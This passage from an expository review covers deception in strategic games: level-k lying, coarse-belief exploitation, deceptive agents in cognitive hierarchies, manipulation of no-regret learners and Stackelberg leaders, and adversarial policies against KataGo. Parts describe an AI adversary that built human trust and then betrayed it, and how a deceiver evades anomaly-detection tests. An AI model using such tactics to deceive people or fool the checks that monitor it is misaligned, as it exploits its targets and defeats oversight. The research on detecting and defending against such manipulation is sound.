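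Experience may not correct such a mistake. Suppose a level-1 player is unsure about its opponent but considers only level-0 opponents of various kinds. Under Bayes's rule, a possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, so the player settles on the level-0 opponent that fits best. Adding the missing possibility is also difficult. A level-2 opponent models the level-1 player, so to represent that opponent, the player would need a model of itself inside its model of the opponent, and the inner copy would need to contain the same model again. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, conclude from this self-reference that agents with shallow models are "doomed to be manipulated" by agents with deeper ones.

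### Lying about an invasion

Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) uses this case to model lying between enemies. The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* add numbers, exaggerated for clarity. The table gives the Allies' gain, which equals the Germans' loss.

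| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

In equilibrium, a free message between such enemies carries no information. If it did, the Germans would benefit from using it, and the Allies would do better to make it uninformative. Crawford instead starts from a level-0 sender who tells the truth and a level-0 receiver who believes what it hears. He argues that people begin with the literal meaning of a message, even one from an enemy, before they think about motives. Repeated best responses then give the following pattern.

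| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes the message |
| 1 | Lies | Believes the message |
| 2 | Lies | Assumes the opposite |
| 3 | Tells the truth | Assumes the opposite |
| 4 | Tells the truth | Believes the message |

A player always beats an opponent who reasons exactly one level below it. Crawford finds an example in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy road or an awful one. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the awful road and lights campfires there. The fires correctly signal where Kongming is, but Cao Cao takes them for a trick, chooses that road and is caught. Kongming reasoned at level 3 and Cao Cao at level 2.

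A larger lead in reasoning depth can be useless, however, because depth helps only if the deeper player is also right about how deeply its opponent reasons. For example, a level-4 receiver believes the message because it expects a truthful level-3 sender, so a level-1 liar beats it.

Crawford's 2003 model adds "sophisticated" players, who know how common each kind of player is and choose their best strategy accordingly. If sophisticated players are common on both sides, messages make no difference to the outcome. If they are rare, a sophisticated Allied commander sends whichever message deceives the most common kind of level-k receiver, then lands in Normandy, the smaller prize.

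The sophisticated sender's choice of the smaller prize depends on what other senders do. Every level-k sender above level 0 is confident that its message will work, so it attacks Calais, where success is worth 2. Suppose a sophisticated German commander receives a message that comes from a level-k sender four times in five, and otherwise from a sophisticated sender who will attack Normandy. Defending Calais is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 to him, while defending Normandy is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4. He therefore defends Calais, and loses when the sender is sophisticated. His probabilities were still correct, and Crawford describes the rational players in such equilibria as exploiting others without being fooled themselves. The commander is like the judge who convicts some innocent people after an investigation she understands.

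Level-k reasoning also helps to explain why people in cheap-talk experiments communicate more than equilibrium theory predicts. Because the reasoning starts from truthful senders and trusting receivers, some truth and trust remain after a few steps of strategic thinking. Crawford reviews an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and wanted the receiver's action to exceed it by 0, 1 or 2. Even with a gap of 2, where theory predicts that messages carry no information, senders who saw higher numbers sent higher messages. With a gap of 1 or 2, receivers chose actions that were too high given how senders behaved. This is clearer evidence of misjudgement than Cai and Wang's results.

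### Correct averages and a badly timed lie

A target can also misjudge an opponent by using statistics that are accurate but too coarse. In *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), agents know only broad but correct facts about an opponent's strategy, and they draw the simplest conclusions that fit those facts.

As an illustration, suppose an adviser makes five reports, and only the fifth concerns a decision that matters much. Half of all advisers are honest. The others tell the truth four times and lie on the fifth report. A target that knows only the overall frequency of lies believes, correctly, that dishonest advisers lie 20 per cent of the time. But it assumes that the rate is the same for every report. After four true reports, it lowers the probability that the adviser is dishonest from 0.5 to

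0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.29,

and puts the chance of a lie in the fifth report at 0.29 × 0.2, or about 6 per cent. The true chance is 50 per cent, because both kinds of adviser always tell the truth in the first four reports. The target has treated a worthless record as evidence of good character. Ettinger and Jehiel connect such reasoning with what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining behaviour by a person's character when the situation explains it better.

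More data of the same kind would not help this target, because its figure of 20 per cent is already right. It needs separate figures for important and unimportant reports. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people in complex environments must form expectations about so many situations that they are unlikely to gather enough evidence on each, so they tend to rely on coarse summaries of how others behave.

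Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested the theory in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. Senders with opposed interests told the truth until the key period and then lied about 25 per cent of the time, and this tactic earned more than the other strategies observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no extra caution in the key period. Standard equilibrium theory did not predict these results, but a model in which three quarters of participants reasoned coarsely fitted them well. Fully rational receivers can face the same tactic. In Sobel's 1985 theory of credibility, as summarised by Crawford, an enemy tells the truth until it has a sufficiently important opportunity to lie. But rational receivers would become more cautious as the stakes rise, unlike most receivers in the experiment.

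### Passing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues simulate a deceiver who builds a false impression through its actions alone. They count a policy as deceptive if it meets four conditions. The deceiver must expect to earn at least as much from the policy as from any other. For some part of the game, the target must consider a false description of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one. The false belief must lead the target to choose worse actions than it would if it saw through the deception. And the deceiver must model others more deeply than the target does, so that the target cannot recognise the deception.

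Neither Sobel nor Ward and colleagues require the last of these conditions. The weak defender in the war game deceives an attacker who understands its strategy perfectly, so deception doesn't always depend on one player modelling the other more deeply. The condition about worse choices is also hard to check, because the target can't work out what it would have done if it had reasoned more deeply. Alon and colleagues instead compare the target's reward with the reward it expected, although bad luck can also cause a shortfall.

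The main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver assumes that it faces one of three simple senders. One picks its offers uniformly at random. The other two each insist on keeping a minimum share of the money, a tenth for one and half for the other. These two start with offers close to zero, raise them after a refusal and never go above an offer that the receiver has already accepted, so the receiver haggles with them by refusing low offers. Refusing a random sender's offer has no effect on later offers, so the receiver does best to accept every offer from it.

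The deceiver also wants to keep at least a tenth or at least half, but it can simulate the receiver's beliefs and plan all 12 rounds around them. It opens with a fairly high offer. Suppose one of the haggling senders would open with 0.5 once in a hundred games, while the random sender does so once in eleven. If the receiver thought the two equally likely beforehand, it would now consider the random sender about nine times as likely. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is exactly as likely to make a given run of low offers as any other run of the same length, so the receiver keeps accepting.

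Alon and colleagues report that the deceiver keeps 40 per cent more than the receiver expects if it insists on a tenth, and 70 per cent more if it insists on half. The false belief takes away the receiver's only bargaining power, which is its ability to refuse. The deceiver gains by seeming too erratic to influence, and doesn't need to seem kind or honest. This disguise works only because the receiver believes that random senders exist, but Alon and colleagues argue that deception will occur whenever the receiver would treat some other kind of sender in a way that suits the deceiver better.

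They find the same pattern in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may know which. The column player sees the row player's moves but learns the payoffs only at the end. The numbers in the tables are the row player's gains.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
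| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player that expects random replies prefers the top row in the first table, where the top row averages 2 and the bottom row averages 2/3. In the second table, it prefers the bottom row. The column player can therefore infer the table from the row and choose the column where the payoff is 0. A deeper row player exploits this inference by opening with the bottom row when the first table applies. The column player concludes that the second table applies, chooses left and loses 4. In the simulations, the gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points.

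A column player who reasons one step deeper than the deceiver sees through the trick and chooses the right-hand column, which earns it 2 each time the deceiver plays the bottom row. The deceiver cannot model such an opponent, so it attributes the surprising moves to chance. It is now making the kind of mistake it had exploited in a shallower player.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

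Alon and colleagues' defence relies on the deceiver having to act differently at some point from the sender it imitates, because otherwise it would gain nothing from the imitation. The receiver can look for that difference without knowing who the deceiver is or what its goals are.

One test checks whether the opponent's behaviour is typical of a given type. For a type whose moves are independent of one another, the receiver can compare how often each move has occurred with how often it should. For a type that reacts to earlier rounds, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of moves and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. If the opponent's actual sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones, the receiver rules that type out.

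The other test uses the receiver's own reward. For each type, the receiver simulates how much it should have earned so far, and it rules the type out if its actual total falls outside a chosen range of the simulated totals. In Alon and colleagues' version, an unexpectedly high total also rules a type out, although they say a user could limit the test to low totals.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test in any round. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every offer from then on, so both players get nothing. This hurts the receiver too, but the threat is effective because the deceiver's deeper model lets it simulate the receiver and foresee the punishment. In the game with two payoff tables, the receiver switches to its maximin strategy instead.

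In the ultimatum game, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent in one set of simulations, but the receiver did not always earn more. Without the defence, the receiver earned about 0.1 per round from a deceiver. Against the deceiver that insisted on a tenth, the best settings raised this to about 0.2, but some settings reduced it by more than half. The deceiver that insisted on half quickly triggered the punishment. Both players' earnings then usually fell, the deceiver's substantially and the receiver's to less than 0.1. The receiver earned more than 0.1 only when both tests were at their loosest setting.

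The defence also led the receiver to punish senders who really were random. A receiver who accepts everything from a random sender earns 0.5 per round on average, but the defence reduced this to about 0.4 even with loose tests. The probability of a false alarm during the game was just under a half at the loosest setting and close to 1 at the strictest. One reason is that the loosest reward test accepts only the middle 80 per cent of simulated totals, so about one random sender in five fails any single check. A sender who passes in one round may fail in the next, and a single failure triggers the alarm.

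The defence's best reported gain against a deceiver was 0.1 per round, and its smallest reported loss against a random sender was also 0.1. At those figures, it avoids a net loss only if deceivers are at least as common as random senders. If no single setting achieved both figures, deceivers would have to be even more common. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is overly aggressive and that no setting was best against every kind of sender.

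They also assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the tests work. It still poses as random, but varies its offers so that they don't compress too well and adds enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total just inside the accepted range. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) concede that the defence gives a deeper agent one more thing to manipulate, though that agent has less freedom to exploit the target.

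The reward test is harder to cheat than the compression test because the deceiver can pass it only by giving the receiver enough reward. Suppose the receiver accepts every offer and requires its total to be above the lowest tenth of what a random sender would give. A total of 0.1 is enough after one round, but the receiver requires roughly 2.0 after six rounds and 4.6 after twelve, so a deceiver that starts with low offers must make higher ones later. In the simulations, the deceiver that insisted on a tenth stayed within the limits until doing so no longer benefited it, then triggered the punishment and ended the bargaining.

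### Whether shallower agents are doomed

The claim that shallow agents are doomed to be manipulated depends on a strict hierarchy in which each agent considers only opponents exactly one step below it. Alon and colleagues note that an opponent more than one step below the agent could also trigger their defence, even though the agent would be able to model such an opponent. They suggest including all the lower levels in future work. Including them would not let an agent represent a deeper opponent, but the agent could still leave some probability for an opponent it cannot describe and decide in advance how to respond. Their defence does much the same thing, since it is triggered when none of the types the agent knows fits the opponent.

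In some games, deeper reasoning also stops helping after a few levels. A level-3 player in the betting game never accepts a losing bet, so an opponent who reasons to level 10 has no further advantage over it.

An agent can sometimes do without a model of its opponent. In the invasion game, the Germans could ignore the message and defend Calais with probability 0.6. They would then lose 0.2 on average whether the Allies attacked Calais (−0.6 + 2 × 0.4) or Normandy (0.6 − 0.4), no matter how many steps ahead the Allies had reasoned. The Germans need only the payoff table to compute this maximin strategy. In the game with two payoff tables, a column player who always chooses right never loses more than 2 in a round. The gap between the players' payoffs is then at most 4, compared with an average of 7 when the deception worked.

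Such protection gives up the chance to exploit a weaker opponent. A German commander who correctly recognised a level-1 liar would gain 1, but the maximin strategy loses 0.2 against the same sender. The strategy also requires the correct payoffs and a complete list of options, so a deceiver who can distort either can still do harm.

Maximin is much less useful when the players can gain from cooperating. In the ultimatum game, the sender can always offer nothing, so the receiver can guarantee itself no more than 0. Alon and colleagues reject maximin for such games because it prevents the agent from benefiting from shared interests. An opponent can even use true commitments to steer a maximin player towards a worse result, as in Artemov and Prud'homme's example above.

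But a receiver in the ultimatum game can also commit, for example to refusing every offer below 0.4. If the deceiver knows this, its best reply is to offer 0.4, since that leaves it 0.6, more than the 0.1 or 0.5 it needs. The receiver then earns 0.4 per round, compared with about 0.1 when the deceiver fools it, and never has to work out who the sender is. With a truly random sender, it would earn about 0.45 per round, slightly less than the 0.5 it could get by accepting everything. The receiver's earnings against both senders are higher than those Alon and colleagues report for their defence.

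The rule requires the receiver to know roughly how much senders are willing to give up. A sender who insisted on keeping 0.7 would never offer 0.4, and both players would end up with nothing. The sender must also believe that the receiver will actually turn down 0.3.

A shallow agent could instead try to deepen its model of the opponent by reasoning more or by learning from repeated encounters. Alon and colleagues warn that extra reasoning could turn into an arms race that takes a lot of computation, and that an opponent who knows how the agent learns can manipulate that learning.

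## Opponents who shape what a learner learns

A target that ignores every message still learns from what its opponent does, and an opponent who knows how the target learns can choose its actions to shape what it learns. Suppose Anna and Ben play rock-paper-scissors many times, and Ben always plays the move that would have beaten Anna's last one. Anna, who knows this, opens with rock, then plays scissors to beat Ben's paper, and wins every later round the same way.

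| Round | Anna plays | Ben plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Anything | Not yet predictable |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper, which beats rock | Anna |
| 3 | Paper | Rock, which beats scissors | Anna |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors, which beats paper | Anna |

Ben remembers Anna's moves correctly, and his reply would win if she repeated one. But she can work out his next move as soon as she has made her own, so she wins every round after the first. A longer memory would not be enough to protect him, because if he counted all her past moves and played the best reply to the totals, she could do the same count and predict his reply. He could protect himself by choosing at random, which is the maximin strategy here and breaks even on average.

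### Regret

Computer scientists often judge a learner by its regret, which compares what it earned with what it would have earned by sticking to the best single action. Write aₜ for the learner's action in round t, oₜ for the opponent's, and u for the learner's payoff. Then

regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, oₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, oₜ).

Anna and Ben play 300 rounds, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They draw the first round, and Ben loses the other 299. Anna plays each move 100 times, so Ben would have broken even by playing any single move throughout. His regret is therefore 299, or almost 1 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so its expected regret per round shrinks towards zero.

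Many standard no-regret algorithms are also mean-based. A mean-based learner tracks how much each action would have earned so far and has only a tiny probability of playing one whose total is well behind the highest. It is harder to predict from round to round than Ben is, but anyone who knows the totals can usually tell what it will do.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study how much an opponent, which they call the optimiser, can gain from a no-regret learner. They compare the optimiser's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing first to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the other player sees the commitment and makes its best reply. Ties between best replies go in favour of the player who commits, as they did for the prosecutor who committed to an investigation.

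An optimiser can earn close to its Stackelberg value per round against a no-regret learner. It plays nearly the same strategy every round, adjusted slightly to break ties, and the learner gradually settles on the best reply. The proof assumes that each of the learner's actions is sometimes better than any mixture of the others. The guarantee can fail with more than one learner, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimiser facing two such learners earns less than its Stackelberg value.

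Deng and colleagues also show that an optimiser can sometimes do much better. Their example is the game below, where 0.1 replaces a number that they let shrink towards zero. The optimiser chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

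The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which earns it 2. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right, and exactly 0 when the learner plays Left. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

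Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. It begins with Left and chooses Right at the one later tie. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
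| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

The optimiser averages 0.9 per round, which approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks. Middle is the learner's best reply in every round of the second half, but the learner never plays it, because Middle's total is −500 after 500 rounds of Top and only gets back to 0 when the game ends.

The learner finishes with 0 and has no regret, because Middle and Right would each have earned 0 over the whole game and Left would have lost 450. Its records are also accurate, but it has merged two situations that it needed to keep apart, like Ettinger and Jehiel's target, which knew how often an adviser lied but not when.

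### Why low swap regret protects the learner

Swap regret is a stricter measure that can detect this mistake. For each action, the gain is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best alternative in every round where it chose that action. Swap regret is the sum of these gains. In the example, the learner chose Right 450 times, and Middle would have earned 1 more each time. Its swap regret is therefore 450, although its ordinary regret is zero.

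Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an optimiser cannot average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Over the rounds in which such a learner chose Right, the optimiser played some mixture of Top and Bottom. Right must be a best reply to that mixture, or close to one, since otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping it for another action. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimiser can earn from any mixture when the learner makes a best reply, so the optimiser cannot average noticeably more than that over those rounds. The same argument applies to the rounds in which the learner chose Left or Middle.

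Ordinary no-regret learning already gives this protection when the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. It also does so in any game where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, such as rock-paper-scissors. A no-regret Ben would therefore lose almost nothing per round to Anna in the long run.

The protection is available in practice, since Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. A learner that uses a mean-based algorithm gets little protection from the optimiser not knowing which one it is, because Deng and colleagues' two-stage plan works against every mean-based algorithm in their example game.

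Finding the best plan is harder. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's totals as a position on a map, where each region stands for one of the learner's actions, and the optimiser looks for the most profitable route. They left open how to compute that route, and *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) examines whether an efficient method exists. An optimiser with more computing power might find better routes, but a very simple route is enough in the example.

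### Pretending to have different payoffs

The learner can also be the player who commits first. To choose a good commitment, it has to know how the other player, the follower, will reply. It may try to learn this from the follower's behaviour, but the follower can then act as if its payoffs were different.

For example, a seller offers the same buyer one item each round. Each item costs £4 to make and is worth £9 to the buyer, but the seller doesn't know the buyer's value. The seller starts at £10 and lowers the price by £1 each round until the buyer buys, then keeps the price there. A buyer who acts on its true value, and buys when indifferent, refuses £10 and accepts £9. Over 100 rounds, the seller makes a profit of £495 and the buyer gains nothing.

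Suppose the buyer instead acts as if the item were worth only £5 to it. It refuses the first five prices, then buys at £5 for the remaining 95 rounds. It gains £380, and the seller's profit falls to £95. The buyer misleads the seller without saying anything, because its refusals look exactly like those of a buyer who really values the item at £5. It can't push the price below £4, because the seller would rather not sell than accept less.

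*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who imitate another type of follower in this way. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) lets the follower imitate any payoffs. It proves that the follower can always compute the false payoffs that benefit it most in polynomial time, so the computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game. The follower can also choose false payoffs that leave the leader only one equilibrium to settle on, while giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff. Deceiving a leader who learns this way therefore does not require a large computational advantage, provided the follower knows the leader's payoffs.

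A leader can plan for imitation. In the 2019 model, it commits in advance to a policy that specifies what it will do for each type it might learn. Suppose half of all buyers value the item at £9 and half at £5. If every buyer revealed its value, the seller would make an average of £3 per round. If the seller adjusts its price to what buyers seem willing to pay, those who value the item at £9 imitate the others, and it makes £1 per round. It can do better by committing to a price of £9 and ignoring refusals. It then sells only to the buyers who value the item at £9, and averages £2.50 per round.

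### Whether learning closes an information gap

The seller can take as many rounds as it likes to learn, but *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) shows that time alone is sometimes not enough to solve this kind of problem. In the paper's model, two players repeat the same game many times. One knows all the payoffs, while the other knows only which games are possible and how likely each one is, and may have an imperfect clue about which one they are playing. Each player chooses a complete learning algorithm in advance, and the algorithms are in equilibrium if neither player could do noticeably better in the long run by switching to another.

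The fully informed player can always earn its Stackelberg value in at least one such equilibrium. But in some games, no equilibrium lets the less-informed player average its own Stackelberg value, however many rounds they play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this with two games in which the less-informed player has the same payoffs, so it can't tell from its payoffs which game it is in. The informed player prefers how its opponent would behave in the first game, so it acts as if they were playing that game even when they are playing the second.

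The seller is in the same position. Its profit depends only on the price and on whether the buyer buys, so it can't learn the buyer's true value from its own accounts. To average £3, it would have to charge £9 to every buyer who values the item at £9. Such a buyer could gain £4 per round by imitating the other buyers, so this would not be an equilibrium.

A good clue about which game it is playing is not always enough for the less-informed player to earn its Stackelberg value. For any level of accuracy short of certainty, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a pair of games in which that player falls short. In some equilibria, the less-informed player eventually works out which game it is playing but still cannot use that knowledge to earn its Stackelberg value. If its algorithm used the knowledge this way, the informed player would have chosen a different algorithm and concealed the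 truth from the start.

Earlier research was more optimistic because it usually assumed that the other player made its best reply in each round without considering what the reply revealed. Such a buyer would accept any price up to £9, so the seller would soon learn the buyer's value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead assume that both players plan ahead.

There are two exceptions. The first is that the less-informed player can earn its Stackelberg value if it receives outside evidence that becomes more accurate over time. For example, the seller might find out what the buyer charges when it resells the item. This helps because the buyer can no longer use refusals to control what the seller knows.

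The other exception arises when neither player starts with complete information. In one of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' examples, one action gives the less-informed player a payoff between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, so that player can identify the game by trying the action once. The other player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it learns nothing from them and loses its information advantage after one round.

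### Opponent shaping

In the examples so far, someone worked out the deceiver's plan in advance. Machine learning researchers have also built agents that learn to influence other learners, a practice called opponent shaping. An ordinary learning agent treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. LOLA, a 2018 method from Foerster and colleagues, instead makes the agent estimate how its own behaviour will change what the opponent learns next and take that effect into account.

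Shaping what an opponent learns can benefit both sides. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two ordinary learning agents almost always end up defecting. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a later and simpler shaping method, learned to play tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move.

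Shaping is riskier for a learner who cannot shape the opponent in return. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained neural networks to imitate how people learn in simple games, and then trained AI adversaries to steer those networks. The adversaries could also steer real people. One that was rewarded only for its own earnings built up trust and then betrayed it, while another that was rewarded for equal outcomes led people towards fairer ones.

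### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

An opponent can gain an advantage by concentrating on one target, even if it plays badly against everyone else. In July 2026, for example, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the leading Go program, KataGo, by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months and played with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The handicap was worth about 18 points, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, and Shin had said that humans cannot beat AI in an even game.

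*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Go expert on the research team gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone advantage and still won. The expert had learned the winning strategy from an AI system that loses to human amateurs.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained attackers by having them play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not directly access its parameters. When an attacker looked ahead, it used this network to predict KataGo's replies, much as Anna used Ben's rule.

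The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training used only 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

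The researchers trained another attacker against the modified program, using about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's training took. This attacker lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then encircles and captures the ring of stones KataGo has formed. This "cyclic" attack also worked against the original program, even when KataGo searched extremely deeply.

| KataGo's search per move (positions examined) | Games the attacker won |
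|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, but they show that searching more positions reduces the weakness without removing it.

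KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it was still confident many moves after its position had become hopeless.

Both players can see the whole Go board, so the attacker had no private information. Ward and colleagues' theorem that nobody has an incentive to deceive a target about what it observes does not rule out such attacks, because KataGo could see the stones but had to compute who was winning, and it got that wrong. The attacker found a weakness that remained after self-play training. It did not teach KataGo the error, since the network doesn't change during a game.

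### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games (0.08 per cent) from positions that arise in the cyclic attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

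In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design was causing the vulnerability.

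| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style search per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | New attack that does not use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
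| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks more difficult. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move. After the nine rounds, the program could also beat all the earlier attackers. But as *Beyond the Board* (2024) notes, this resistance did not carry over to attackers the program had not faced. People see little difference between the cyclic attacks and can easily learn to defend against them, whereas the programs seem to learn each version separately.

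Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took much less computing power than creating one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. An attacker that moves last still has the advantage, because it needs to find only one remaining weakness. The final attacker used 26 per cent as much computing power as the program it faced, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent.

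The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct certain misjudgements. They suggest training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or using methods that have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so it is unclear whether the version Shin played in 2026 has the same weakness.

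They also suggest letting the program keep learning while others are trying to exploit it. Deng and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because in games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an opponent cannot exploit a no-regret learner indefinitely, whereas a fixed program can lose to the same trick every time. But the guarantee only holds in the long run, and Go has so many possible strategies that a program could lose many games before it benefited.

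## Offers and evidence chosen by someone who knows more

A better-informed opponent can also profit without lying or disguising its behaviour. It can accept only the deals that suit it, or show only the facts that help its case. The target loses if it treats these selected deals or facts as typical.

### The takeover problem

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*, devised a problem that isolates this mistake. One company wants to buy another, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Only the owner knows how the project turned out. The target is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the bidder. The bidder makes a single offer, which the owner accepts if it is at least what the target is worth to the owner.

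An accepted offer of 60 loses the bidder 15 on average. The owner accepts 60 only if the firm is worth 60 or less, and such firms are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the bidder. Many people instead expect a profit of 15, because they reason that the firm is worth 50 on average to its owner and therefore 75 to the bidder. In general, a successful bid of b buys a firm worth b/2 on average to its owner and 0.75b to the bidder, so the bidder loses b/4 on average. The chance of success is b/100, so the average loss per bid is b²/400.

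| Bid | Chance that the owner accepts | Average worth to the bidder of the firms it buys | Average loss per purchase | Average loss per bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 40% | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 60 | 60% | 45 | 15 | 9 |
| 75 | 75% | 56 | 19 | 14 |

The best bid is zero, even though any firm would be worth more to the bidder than to its owner. The owner hasn't deceived anyone, because the bidder makes its only choice before the owner acts.

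*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people without payment and to 66 who could earn money. Over 90 per cent of each group made a positive bid, and most bid between 50 and 75. In a later experiment, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and learned after each one what the firm had been worth. Only five of them learned to bid a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slightly in the last few rounds.

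One reason may be that the feedback is noisy. The bidder profits on one purchase in three, when the firm's value to its owner is between two thirds of the bid and the full bid. When an offer is rejected, the bidder also learns that the firm would have been worth more than the bid, which might tempt people to bid higher next time.

### Why people overlook the selection

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2007) removed the owner from the problem. Participants saw 100 cards face down on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. They made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Average bids in the different versions were between 29 and 39, lower than in the original experiments but still too high. Practice on a simpler version and fuller instructions helped, raising the share of zero bids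 from about 8 per cent to 40 per cent.

Charness and Levin also changed the range of values to 20 to 119, in case participants were bidding only because a bid of zero is boring. With this range, the best bid is about 40, and any bid much above 60 loses money on average. Participants bid an average of 63 with brief instructions and 68 with detailed ones.

The participants seem to have had difficulty working out what a successful bid would imply about the card. They could not have misjudged another player's motives, because there was no other player. When Charness and Levin presented a version with only two card values as a choice between lotteries, with the odds and prizes already worked out, about 80 per cent chose correctly.

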